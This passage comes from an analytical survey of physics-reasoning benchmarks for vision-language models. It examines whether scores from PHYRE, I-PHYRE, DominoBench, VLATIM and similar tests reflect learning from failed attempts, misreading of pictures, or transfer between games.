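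The first row doesn't rule out that o3 learned from its failed attempts. The random baseline, which learns nothing, also fell short of the formula, because the formula assumes that every puzzle is equally hard. Facebook AI found that a random player solves a few PHYRE puzzles within a handful of attempts but needs thousands for others.

For a given first-try average, repeated tries always solve fewer puzzles if the puzzles differ in difficulty. Suppose a player solves an average of 3 per cent of 1,000 puzzles on the first try. If every puzzle has a 3 per cent chance of being solved, ten tries solve about 26 per cent of them. If 100 puzzles have a 20 per cent chance and the rest about 1.1 per cent, the first-try average is the same, but ten tries solve only about 18 per cent. The player soon solves most of the easy puzzles and then keeps failing at the hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues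 (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, where language models made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The formula held for each problem separately, but the average success rate over all problems rose much more slowly, because a small share of them had a tiny chance of success.

A score above the formula means that later tries were better than the first, but a score below it does not rule out learning. The random baseline ended 28 per cent below its formula value, which gives a rough idea of how much differences in difficulty lower a score. With the same shortfall, o3 would have scored about 18 per cent, but it scored 23. This hints at some learning, though the puzzles that are easy for o3 may not be the ones that are easy for a random player. Settling the question would require results for each puzzle, and the published tables give only averages.

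### Better on the second attempt

The next table shows the percentage of still-unsolved puzzles that each player solved on a given PHYRE attempt, calculated from the cumulative scores.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Random baseline | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a player's tries are independent, this percentage can only fall as the easy puzzles run out. It rose from the first attempt to the second for ten of the 16 models, including o3, so something about having failed once helped them.

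A model can do better after a failed attempt without understanding why it missed. Xu and colleagues count an invalid move as an attempt, whereas the original PHYRE rules did not. A model that opens with an invalid placement is told so and moves the ball elsewhere, which requires no physics. The ban on repeating a failed choice also helps a model that would otherwise keep making the same bad move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended far above its formula value, which would normally suggest a lot of learning, but its result looks more like recovery from poor first attempts. Those attempts were worse than random play, and afterwards it solved between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of the remaining puzzles per attempt, about the random baseline's rate.

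Gemini 2.5 Pro is more likely to have learned from its failed attempts. It started above random play, solved about 2 per cent of the remaining puzzles on each of attempts two to six, and finished 2.3 points above the formula. But the gain is small, and invalid openings could also explain it.

At DeepPHY's low temperature setting, ten independent tries at one puzzle would mostly repeat the first, and would succeed much less often than the formula predicts. The variety in a model's ten attempts comes from the growing record of failures and the ban on repeats. A fairer control would therefore give a model the list of moves it may not repeat, but no pictures of what happened. If that version solved as many puzzles as the normal one, the model learned nothing from the pictures.

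Success rates can rise steeply over many tries even when a model learns nothing from its failures. The trained PHYRE solvers worked down a ranked list of moves and never used what happened in a failed run to choose the next move in that puzzle. Facebook AI listed this as a weakness to fix.

### AUCCESS, a score for solving early

Facebook AI wanted to reward players for needing few attempts, so it combined the whole curve into one number called AUCCESS. Let *s*ₖ be the percentage of puzzles solved within *k* attempts, with *k* running from 1 to 100. Then

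AUCCESS = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, with *w*ₖ = log(*k* + 1) − log *k*

The weights shrink quickly, from 15 per cent of the total for the first attempt to about 2 per cent for the tenth and 0.2 per cent for the hundredth. A player who solves every puzzle on the first attempt scores 100, one who always needs two attempts scores 85, and one who always needs eleven scores 48.

DeepPHY doesn't use AUCCESS, but its ten-attempt curves are enough to calculate a version that stops at ten attempts. On that version, o3 scores 10.5 and the random baseline scores 3.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more puzzles than the baseline within ten attempts but also scores 3.2, because it solved them late. Qwen-3B scores 4.3 despite solving fewer puzzles than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it solved more in the early attempts.

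AUCCESS therefore reduces the reward for persistence alone, but it doesn't separate early skill from learning. A player who solves 20 per cent of the puzzles on the first attempt and none afterwards scores 20, as does a player who solves none on the first attempt and 23.5 per cent on the second.

### High scores and high chance in I-PHYRE

In I-PHYRE, the player removes blocks at chosen times so that the red balls fall into a pit. Within ten attempts, o3 solved 81.67 per cent of the puzzles, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of real ability to plan over time and reason about causes. But the random baseline solved 62.5 per cent, so I-PHYRE is much easier to solve by chance than PHYRE.

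The first attempt is better evidence of skill, because the model has only the picture to go on. On that attempt, o3 solved 39.17 per cent of the 40 puzzles (about 16), and the random baseline solved 20.5 per cent (about eight). Eleven of the 16 models beat random play on the first attempt, but only five did after ten attempts. Most models got useful information from the picture at the start, but gained less from nine more attempts than the random baseline did.

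Qwen-3B, the extreme case, had the second-highest first-attempt score, behind o3, but it solved only one more puzzle in forty on the second attempt and none after that, and finished fourteenth. It was probably repeating its earlier answers. The I-PHYRE instructions tell a model to avoid approaches that have failed, but the published version doesn't include the list of removals the model submitted last time. It includes a picture from the failed run and a list of possible mistakes, such as removing a block too early, that is the same after every failure. Without its previous answer, a model has little chance of correcting it.

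o3 did keep gaining. Of the puzzles it missed at first, it solved 70 per cent in the next nine attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the random baseline, and o3's leftover puzzles were probably harder. Xu and colleagues see learning in its low average of 2.84 attempts per solved puzzle. That average is weak evidence, since nearly half of the puzzles o3 solved fell on the first attempt, before it could have learned anything.

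### Asking for a prediction first

DeepPHY's prediction prompt requires the model to predict the result of its move as well as name the move. In PHYRE, 12 of the 16 models scored lower with this prompt than with the direct prompt, and in I-PHYRE 13 did. o3 fell from 23.06 to 21.40 per cent in PHYRE and from 81.67 to 76.67 per cent in I-PHYRE. Scores should have risen if the models could already predict outcomes and only needed prompting to do so.

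The effect varied widely between games and models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68 to 43 per cent in Pooltool billiards, where the starting tables make any score hard to trust, but rose from 58.33 to 67.50 in I-PHYRE. Claude 4.0 Sonnet gained the most in PHYRE, rising from 2.45 to 12.86 per cent. Under the direct prompt, it had solved almost no more puzzles after its fourth attempt and ended well below random play. That prompt allows only the move in the reply, so the prediction may have helped simply by letting the model write before it chose.

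Xu and colleagues suggest that making a prediction adds to the load on a model already at its limit. The model may instead decide on a move first, so that the prediction only describes the move's intended result. Comparing each prediction with the simulator's result would help decide between these explanations, but DeepPHY measures only whether and how quickly a model solves a level.

Kinetix, the game with motors and thrusters, offers a clearer case than Claude 4.0 Sonnet's near-identical settings for the jointed arm. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move an object up and to the right. It correctly predicted the result of its first move, which brought the object closer to the target. It then repeated exactly the same move, and the object hit an obstacle.

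The same move produces a different motion the second time because the object is already moving. Under a constant push, an object that starts at rest travels three times as far during the second interval as during the first. A sentence such as "the object will move up and to the right" is true of both moves, so it doesn't distinguish them. To avoid the obstacle, the model needed at least a rough estimate of the speed, which it could have made by comparing the last two pictures.

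Kinetix allows only one run per level, so a higher score can't come from restarting. With labelled parts and the direct prompt, five of the 16 models beat the random baseline's 21.40 per cent, and o3 came first with 26.89. The comparison by difficulty shows where the advantage lies:

| Kinetix levels | o3 (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 small | 63.33 | 35.00 |
| 24 medium | 40.28 | 40.28 |
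| 40 large | 10.00 | 6.67 |

Xu and colleagues take the steep fall in scores from small to large levels as a sign that models can't coordinate several motors. Random play falls steeply too, so part of the drop reflects how few sequences of moves solve a large level. On the medium levels, o3 did exactly as well as chance. About two thirds of its overall lead comes from the ten small levels. The prediction prompt barely changed its overall score (27.48 per cent).

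### When the evidence changes and the choice does not

A failed attempt is useful only if the player acts differently because of it. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a game by giving models two versions of a physics problem that differ only in the evidence, a picture of one measurement. The model can stop and answer for free or buy one more measurement first, and the correct choice is the cheapest option that settles the question.

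One kind of problem asks whether a block will slide past a mark after a push. The distance is

*d* = *J*² / (2*μgm*²)

where *J* is the strength of the push (its impulse), *μ* the friction coefficient, *g* the strength of gravity and *m* the mass. Suppose the push is 2 newton-seconds, the mark is at 0.34 metres, and the block weighs either 1 or 2 kilograms. If the picture indicates a friction coefficient of 0.3, the block will slide 0.68 metres or 0.17, depending on its mass, so the model must buy a measurement of the mass. If the picture indicates 0.1, the distances are 2.04 and 0.51 metres. The block passes the mark either way, and the model should stop and answer yes.

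A model that always stops gets one of the two versions right, so it averages 50 per cent. Saha and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model got both right. They tested six open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 288 such pairs. When the models answered immediately, they made the same choice for both pictures in 95.1 to 100 per cent of pairs, and none got both right in more than 0.3 per cent. Qwen 32B still averaged 49.5 per cent on single decisions.

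Allowing two sentences of reasoning made the models change their choice more often, but seldom correctly. Qwen 7B did best, getting both versions right in 5.9 per cent of pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 9.0). Each problem has five options, so random choices would get both versions right 4 per cent of the time, and Qwen 7B's result can't be distinguished from chance.

Some models ignored evidence they already had. When a question needed another measurement and Qwen 3B chose to measure a single property, it chose the one already shown in the picture 83.5 per cent of the time. This resembles repeating a failed move in a game.

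The study doesn't prove that the models can use evidence but fail to look at it. Saha and colleagues also gave them all the numbers in writing and asked only for the answer. They had planned to require 75 per cent accuracy from Qwen 7B, but the best of the six models reached about 50 per cent. A model that can't calculate the distances can't determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Today's leading models would have no difficulty with this formula, so the result applies to small open models. The paired design would work for any model.

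### Describing the miss in words

A model that can't learn from a picture of a failed run may still learn from a description of it. Memery and Subr replaced the pictures in three DeepPHY games, PHYRE, I-PHYRE and Pooltool, with short lists of events taken from the simulator's record of the run. Their system starts with 12 event labels per game, such as "bounce" or "cushion rebound", supplied by a person or a language model. A language model then writes many small programs to detect each event, and an automatic search keeps those that describe similar runs in similar ways. One program for "bounce" tracks an object's height and reports a bounce when the object stops falling and starts to rise.

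They tested open Qwen models from 2026 with ten attempts per level. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the summaries based on human labels.

| Game | Qwen 3.5 2B, pictures | Qwen 3.5 2B, summaries | Qwen 3.6 27B, pictures | Qwen 3.6 27B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 8.11 | 9.32 | 13.23 | 22.20 |
| I-PHYRE | 21.10 | 36.13 | 45.44 | 55.50 |
| Pooltool | 33.30 | 69.96 | 49.37 | 86.47 |

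In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, a summary can only describe a completed run. The two versions of the test should therefore be identical until the first failure, so the gain must come from later attempts. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn from a failed attempt. The gain also grew with the number of event types in the summaries, up to about ten in PHYRE. The smallest model gained almost nothing in PHYRE, so a model also needs some ability to use the information.

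However, the summaries come from the simulator's exact data, while a few pictures of a run can easily miss the moment of a collision. The comparison therefore changes both the amount and the form of the information the model gets.

Even with this help, the 27-billion-parameter model stayed below the 62.5 per cent that DeepPHY's random baseline reached within ten attempts in I-PHYRE. Memery and Subr's table includes no random player, and their version of PHYRE uses a different list of moves from DeepPHY's, so their PHYRE scores have no random baseline.

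The gain in Pooltool is the largest and the hardest to interpret. DeepPHY's random baseline won about a third of its games by the tenth shot, as did the 2-billion-parameter model with pictures. With summaries, the model won 70 per cent. DeepPHY's models apparently saw none of their earlier Pooltool shots, so the summaries may have given the model its only record of earlier shots. The high scores suggest that a model can do much better than chance with the 27 possible shots. But if the games shared a few starting tables, as DeepPHY's seem to have done, the model could instead have learned what works on those tables.

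Models can also be trained to use their failures. For ICPRL, Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on records of several attempts at the same puzzle, so that it would practise choosing a move after seeing what had failed. The training assigned credit to each turn separately, which helps when only one of several moves decided the result. The complete system solved 93.3 per cent of its I-PHYRE test puzzles. Before each move, it also uses a second trained model to estimate how likely each candidate is to succeed, so the score reflects prediction as well as learning from failures.

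### Newer models and more rounds

DeepPHY tested only models from mid-2025 or earlier, and Memery and Subr's reruns used open models of up to 35 billion parameters. The attempt curves therefore don't show how the leading models of late 2026 use failed attempts.

*PhysMent* (2026) tests stronger models, though on physics problems instead of games. A model uses tools to investigate a simulated scene, and the testers vary the maximum number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5 per cent with the fewest rounds to 66.7 per cent with up to twenty, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 27.4 to 56.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best with up to five rounds, at 51.4 per cent, and did worse when allowed more. Claude Opus 4.7 also declined, most clearly in the easy scenes. The extra rounds seem to let models gather more evidence rather than guess again, so luck probably explains little of the rise.

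*PhysMent* also scored how closely a model's reasoning followed what it had observed in the simulator. GLM-5 scored highest on that measure, at 0.744, but ranked fourth in accuracy, so careful use of the observations wasn't enough to produce correct answers. Most models scored below 40 per cent on hard scenes that involved a single physical idea, where the difficulty was carrying out several precise steps with the tools.

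## Do models fail at physics, or at seeing the scene?

Lucky attempts can make a model's score overstate its understanding of physics, and misreading the picture can make the score understate it. To play from a picture, a model has to find the objects, work out a move and write the move down accurately enough, and it fails the level if it gets any of these steps wrong. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, independently, solves about 22 per cent of the levels. So does a model that always plans correctly but gets each of the other two steps right 47 per cent of the time. The scores alone wouldn't show which model is better at physics.

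### The same levels as pictures and as text

A tester can separate failures of physics from failures of seeing by describing the level to the model in words and numbers. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, does this with an existing puzzle game that its makers designed for people and tested on them. The researchers built software around the game so that a model could play a level over several rounds. They compared people and models on the same 28 levels with the same number of attempts.

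| Player | Levels passed |
|---|---|
| People, within four attempts | 61 per cent on average |
| Best model without the game state as text | 9 of 28 (32 per cent) |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the game state as text | 23 of 28 (82 per cent) |

The text was in JSON, a data format that can list objects and their positions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 18 to 51 per cent for nine levels and 64 to 92 per cent for 23, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. But each figure is the best result of its kind, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. No other model passed the human average.

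The researchers conclude that models can reason about physics from text but not from images. They also write that the models can describe Newton's laws in detail but can't apply them to hard problems. The second conclusion doesn't fit Gemini 3 Pro, which evidently could apply the laws once it had the numbers. A tester who saw only the picture results would have badly underrated what models can do in this game.

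It is less clear why the text helped, because replacing a picture with text changes several things at once. The text separates the scene into objects, gives exact positions, and may include properties that a picture doesn't show, such as weight. Exact positions also let a model calculate the outcome. Suppose a plank rests on a pivot, with a block of weight 3 on the left, 60 units from the pivot, and a block of weight 2 on the right, 100 units out. The turning effects are 3 × 60 = 180 and 2 × 100 = 200, so the right side goes down. A model that knows this rule but reads the 60 as 68 from the picture gets 204 for the left side and predicts that the left goes down. With exact numbers it would be right, so its low score on pictures would understate its understanding of physics.

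Another model might read the same picture correctly but fail to treat the distances as relevant. When the text gives the distances as numbers, the model multiplies them, so it improves with text too. It had failed to turn the picture into a physics problem.

Two changes to the test would help separate these cases. The tester could round the positions in the text to about the precision of a quick look, say the nearest twentieth of the scene's width. If Gemini 3 Pro still passed 23 levels, its success would not depend on exact numbers. The tester could also compare the model's own description of the picture with the true one. If the model described the scene correctly and still failed, the cause would be something other than seeing.

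Text can also help when there is nothing to calculate. In *CREATE* (2026), the solver sees pictures that stand for cue words and has to find a word that connects them, such as *river* for *bed*, *bank* and *mouth*. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5 per cent of the puzzles from the pictures, the next best model solved 12.5 per cent, and people averaged 22.8 per cent. When the cue words were in writing, the best model solved 90 per cent. So having to recognise what pictures stand for can lower a model's score by as much as the text changed scores in the physics game. Some of the gap comes from ambiguity, since a picture of a bank could also stand for money.

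Misreadings can also follow a pattern. *Seeing Without Understanding* tests separately whether models see a board game correctly, know its rules and can think ahead. When models misread the board, they tended to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction. With a similar error in a physics puzzle, a model would still describe the ball as above the plank, but it would have every position wrong, so its move would miss.

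### Good plans and bad clicks

*Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability...* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) tested the steps one at a time. Its benchmark, VLATIM, uses The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s puzzle game in which the player completes contraptions. In one, a bowling ball lands on a seesaw and launches a cat towards a mouse, which runs in its wheel and powers an electric mixer.

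VLATIM has five stages. In the first three, the model looks at screenshots:

1. It names objects and marks where they are.
2. It answers questions about their properties and states, such as which wall has the most friction.
3. It explains causes and predicts effects, such as where the bowling ball will land.

In the last two, the model controls the mouse. It first carries out instructions such as placing, rotating or stretching an object, and then must solve six complete levels. It can take up to ten actions per run and sees its latest screenshots and actions.

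The table gives scores out of 100 for the first four stages.

| Model | Naming and locating | Properties and states | Cause and effect | Mouse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0 | 75.5 | 43.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 28.5 | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.5 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 18.9 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

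No model solved a complete level. Triebel and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which they call "Blind Strategists", made sensible plans but clicked in the wrong places. Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS (a model trained to operate computer screens), which they call "Myopic Operators", clicked accurately but could not plan several steps or notice that they were stuck. The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of the four columns, so Gemini 2.5 Flash came first although it was the worst at using the mouse.

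The models' score of zero on complete levels is not evidence about their understanding of physics, because no model managed even the mouse tasks that combined up to three simple operations. A level that needs several operations was therefore out of reach, however well a model understood it. The designers had also left out levels that need a perfectly judged trajectory.

The claim that the strategists understood the physics needs more support as well. Their cause-and-effect scores were below 50, and Triebel and colleagues judged the plans only by reading them, since no model carried one out successfully. To test this, a person could follow a model's written plan click by click and see whether the machine works. Triebel and colleagues suggest a similar setup, in which a larger model decides what to do and a smaller one, such as UI-TARS, does the clicking.

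Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, rounded to the nearest ten. Rounding moves a point by at most five units, or half a per cent of the picture's width. That might be enough to miss a small handle, but GPT-5 mini's clicks were sometimes far off target, so rounding is only a small part of the problem.

In VLATIM, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost doubled its score on written cause-and-effect questions when it was given a list of every kind of object that can appear in the game. The list doesn't explain how the objects behave, so the improvement suggests that much of the difficulty lay in recognising them, though the list may also have helped the model phrase its answers as the grader expected. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which makes its three-point lead over GPT-5 mini hard to trust. VLATIM has no human scores, and its models date from 2025.

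### When passing the subtests doesn't help

If misreading the scene is the main problem, a model should do better on the scenes it reads correctly. In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) tested this on six models, from GPT-4o and o1 to small open models. They used videos from Physion and Physion++ in which an object such as a cone moves towards a goal, perhaps through a hole in a wall. Each video stops early, and the model has to predict whether the object will reach the goal.

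Bagdonaviciute and Vineet added five subtests for each video. Three test perception, meaning whether the model has detected the moving object, the goal, and anything that hides or blocks the path. The other two test physics, meaning how things will move and how they are placed relative to one another. Most models did better on the perception subtests than on the physics ones. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of main questions they answered correctly when they had passed all the subtests of one kind and when they had not.

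| Model | Passed perception | Failed perception | Passed physics | Failed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 54.4 |
| o1 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 48.6 |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 49.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 51.7 |

Seeing the scene correctly made almost no difference to whether models answered correctly. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach the right answer without understanding the scene, and rely on shortcuts instead.

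Most of these correct answers were probably guesses. The main question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent, and nearly all the figures in the table are close to that. A model that knew the answers to 10 of 100 questions and guessed the rest would average 55 correct answers, 45 of them lucky, and no subtest can predict lucky answers. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet also point out that most correct answers came on videos where the model had passed only three or four of the five subtests. But this depends heavily on how many videos fall into each group, since a model that rarely passes all five subtests can have few correct answers in that group.

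The exception is o1, whose accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher when it passed the physics subtests, but only 3.2 points higher when it passed the perception subtests. VideoLLaVA-7B had a similar difference for physics. So for these two models, answering correctly was more closely associated with anticipating the motion than with noticing the objects.

The same study used CLEVRER, a set of simulated collision videos with descriptive, explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions. It tested whether models that got a video's counterfactual questions right also did better on its other questions, and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4o answered 59.1 per cent of the descriptive questions correctly on videos where it got all the counterfactual ones right, and 54.1 per cent where it got none right. But the groups appear to be small. Where InternVL-4B got the counterfactual questions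 right, it scored 5.6 per cent on explanatory and 55.6 per cent on predictive questions, which fits one and ten out of 18 videos. With groups of that size, only very large differences would stand out, such as the drop in the same model's predictive score to 14.5 per cent where it had failed the counterfactual questions.

### Chain reactions from one still picture

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), a much harder test of 30 newer models, also compares pictures with text. The models have to predict a chain reaction from a single still picture. Someone at the top of the scene pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as ledges, pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Any moving object that touches a person kills them, and the model has to name who dies.

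Each scene has a twin in which one measurement differs just enough to change what happens to one person. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the spikes come down, and if it is 1.5 squares wide, they don't. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the opposite outcome in both scenes. As in Saha and colleagues' pairs of problems, a model that ignores the difference is right about that person exactly half the time.

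Ferrara then gave the models hints. The strongest hint included the deciding calculation and the quantities needed for it, but not its result. The table shows the results for all 427 pairs, in per cent.

| Model | Right about the deciding person, no hint | With the calculation | Both scenes fully right, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 |
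| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 |

To test whether the errors came from misreading the pictures, Ferrara replaced each picture with a written description of the exact position, shape and material of every object. On a subset of 124 scenes, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 59 to 64 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 58 to 60, and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 57 to 60. The subset is too small to rule out a true gain of about ten points, but the descriptions clearly didn't solve the problem. Pointing out the deciding step without giving the calculation also helped little, except for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rose from 58 to 73 per cent.

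Ferrara concludes that the models fail at the quantitative step. The four Claude models that answered every item gave both twins the same answer in at least half of the pairs, so they often missed that a threshold had been crossed. The two GPT-6 models did much better without hints and gained little from the calculation, presumably because they already worked out some of the deciding quantities themselves.

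Paired scenes can also reveal a bias towards one answer. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* tested 112 models on whether a physical quantity stays the same when something is transformed, as the amount of water does when someone pours it into a taller glass. It paired each scene in which the quantity stays the same with one in which it changes. The models performed near chance, and those that did better on the first kind of scene did worse on the second, which suggests that they favoured "it stays the same" whatever the picture showed.

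### What a still picture leaves out

A still picture can't show speed. In DominoBench, nothing moves before the push, and the rules give the speed of the first ball (1.5 squares per second) and the strength of gravity (9.81 squares per second every second). A player can therefore work out some later speeds. Suppose the ball rolls down a ramp one square high and then off a ledge two squares high. Ignoring losses, a rolling disc gains speed according to

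*v*² = 1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × 1

which gives 3.9 squares per second. The fall takes 0.64 seconds, so the ball lands 2.50 squares from the ledge. If the ledge were 2.25 squares high, it would land 2.65 squares away. A difference of 0.15 squares can decide whether the ball hits someone, and a rough idea of how chain reactions go won't reveal it.

Other quantities are harder to get from the picture. After several collisions, a ball's speed depends on details that a player can only estimate, and the strongest hint supplied speeds that Ferrara had measured in the simulation. The gain from that hint therefore reflects both knowing which calculation to do and having the numbers for it. Ferrara didn't measure how well the models estimate such speeds on their own, or how well people do on these scenes. Invisible details of the materials at least don't decide the outcomes, because Ferrara discarded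 any scene whose outcome changed when friction rose or fell by a tenth or the objects became slightly bouncier.

### What a benchmark with one kind of input can show

Giving models a text version of the scene raised the best score by 50 percentage points in *Knowing Is Not Seeing*, but by at most about five for the Claude models in DominoBench. The two tests are probably hard for different reasons. DominoBench draws its scenes on a visible grid and asks only who dies, so a model can answer without giving a position. A game player has to turn the scene into a move that works, and small errors in position can spoil it, as in aiming a billiard shot. Some of the contrast may also come from testing different models, because Ferrara gave no Gemini model the text version.

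The effect of text in one game is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another, so a benchmark that offers only pictures can't rely on text results from other games. A model that does well on such a benchmark, and much better than simple strategies would, must be seeing, planning and acting well enough, but if it does badly, any of the three could be at fault. DeepPHY, which numbers the objects in its pictures but has no text version, can show that a model plays Cut the Rope badly, but not whether the model fails to understand how the candy swings.

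*PoolBench* gives the ball positions only in writing, so a model that potted balls in it might still be unable to play from a picture of the table.

A benchmark can offer both a picture and a text version of each level with little extra work, because the simulator already stores the level's state. *iVISPAR* (2025) presents a sliding-tile puzzle as a flat picture, a three-dimensional picture or text, and includes human scores and the shortest solutions. If the text gives masses or speeds that the picture hides, however, the two versions pose different problems, and the difference in a model's scores no longer measures how well it sees.

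In games with several attempts, the model also has to see what its last move did. *VisGym* removed the written feedback from four tasks (two kinds of maze, a sliding-block puzzle and a matchstick puzzle), so the models had to judge from the pictures whether a move had worked. Scores fell on all four. A game with repeated attempts therefore needs one version with the level in text and the results of each move in pictures, and another with the level in pictures and the results in text. Otherwise, a model that plans well but can't see why it missed will look like one that doesn't learn.

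## Does skill trained in one game carry over to another?

A rule of thumb usually fits only one game. "Hit the nearest ball hard" works on some billiards tables, but it doesn't help a player decide where to place a ball in PHYRE or which rope to cut in Cut the Rope. Falling, friction and collisions follow the same laws in all these games, so a player who has learned to predict them in one should have an advantage in the others. Researchers call this transfer, and they test for it by training a model on one game and scoring it on another.

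A trained model's score on a new game needs to be compared with its score before training and with random play. Even a real gain may have little to do with physics, because training can also teach a model to answer in the required format or to try something different after a failure. A low score on the new game is ambiguous too, since a model may understand the game but still answer in the format of the old one.

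### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles in PHYRE

Facebook AI built two tests of transfer into PHYRE. In the easier one, a program trains on 80 of each template's 100 puzzles and plays the other 20. In the harder one, it trains on 20 of the 25 templates and plays the other five. Facebook AI ran both tests on ten different splits and scored them with AUCCESS (maximum 100).

| Program | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
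|---|---|---|
| Random play | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Memorised list of placements | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| Trained network | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| Trained network that keeps learning during the test | no gain | 56.2 |

The memorising program tried 10,000 random placements on the training puzzles and ranked them by how many puzzles each one solved. On unfamiliar templates, it went through the placements in that order, whatever the puzzle looked like. It still beat random play in all ten splits, because some placements solve more puzzles than others. A program can therefore do slightly better than chance on new puzzles without any information about what is in them.

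The program kept a separate list for each familiar template, so it should have scored at least as well there as random play, but it scored far worse. An error, such as a list in reverse order, could explain this, though that is a guess. The result also contradicts Facebook AI's own summary that familiar templates were much easier for every program except the random one.

The trained network scored 36.8 on unfamiliar templates, less than half its score on familiar ones but nearly three times the score of random play. Its score on unfamiliar templates varied with which five it had not seen, from 19.0 to 46.5 across the ten splits, while its score on familiar templates stayed between 75.9 and 79.7. With a single split, the same network could have looked almost incapable of transfer or fairly good at it.

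The network that kept learning did much better, but its 56.2 reflects practice on the new templates as well as transfer. After finishing each test puzzle, it updated itself on the results of up to 100 attempts.

### Better prediction without better play

If the trained network failed on new templates because it scored placements without predicting what would happen, adding a prediction step should help. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a program that drew 1,000 random placements for each puzzle. For each placement, one network predicted the next ten seconds of motion, and another judged from that prediction whether the goal would be reached. The program then tried the most promising placements first.

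On familiar templates, prediction raised the score from 76.7 to 80.0. On unfamiliar ones, the score was about the same with prediction (40.3) as without it (40.7). Prediction helped most in puzzles with many objects, and it stopped helping after about five seconds of predicted motion.

Girdhar and colleagues also found that predictors that tracked each object separately matched the true motion better than one that generated whole images, but the program played best with the image generator. One reason they give is that it is easier to see in an image whether two objects touch than to calculate it from their positions and shapes. The accuracy measure may also have been a poor guide to success in the game. It counted matching pixels on moving objects, but the result of a PHYRE puzzle can depend on whether a ball just clips a ledge, and a predictor can get that wrong even when nearly every pixel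 is right.

*On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from the team that later built I-PHYRE, compared a leading program that predicted the objects' motion with an image classifier. The classifier saw only the starting picture, with the ball in place, and learned to judge whether the placement would work. On familiar templates the two scored about the same, 85.5 for the predictor and 84.2 for the classifier. On unfamiliar templates the classifier scored higher, 56.3 to 50.9.

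Li and colleagues then gave a video classifier different amounts of information about what happened after the ball was placed, in frames one second apart.

| What the classifier saw | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting picture only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| Starting picture and three predicted frames, both networks trained together | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Starting picture and three predicted frames, predictor trained first | 64.9 | 44.3 |
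| Four true frames from the simulator | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| Eight true frames from the simulator | about 95 | about 95 |

With eight true frames, the classifier did as well on templates it had never seen as on familiar ones. Those frames showed most of the run, so it only had to recognise whether the right objects touched. Recognising success therefore carried over almost perfectly, but predicting the motion did not. The results with predicted frames also match the finding of Girdhar and colleagues, since the predictor that trained first made much more accurate frames but led to worse play.

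The picture-only classifier scored more than four times as high as random play on unfamiliar templates without predicting any motion. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned general ideas, such as that the ball should be close to the moving objects to affect them. This is still a rule of thumb, but a broad one that works in most PHYRE puzzles because they all ask the player to set something in motion with one ball. Testing on new templates can therefore distinguish narrow rules from broad ones, but it can't by itself distinguish a broad rule from prediction. Such a rule stops working only when the test changes more, either to a different kind of task or to different physics, such as the weaker gravity discussed for Angry Birds.

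### How far a skill with blocks travels

Vision-language models start with much more general knowledge than the PHYRE networks, so they might transfer better. In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to judge from pictures whether a stack of objects would stand or fall. They then tested it on two-dimensional towers made with a different simulator and on videos in which something pushes a stack. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on each test.

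| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional stacks, as in training | 52.2 | 77.1 |
| Two-dimensional towers | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| Stacks under a push | 50.4 | 50.9 |

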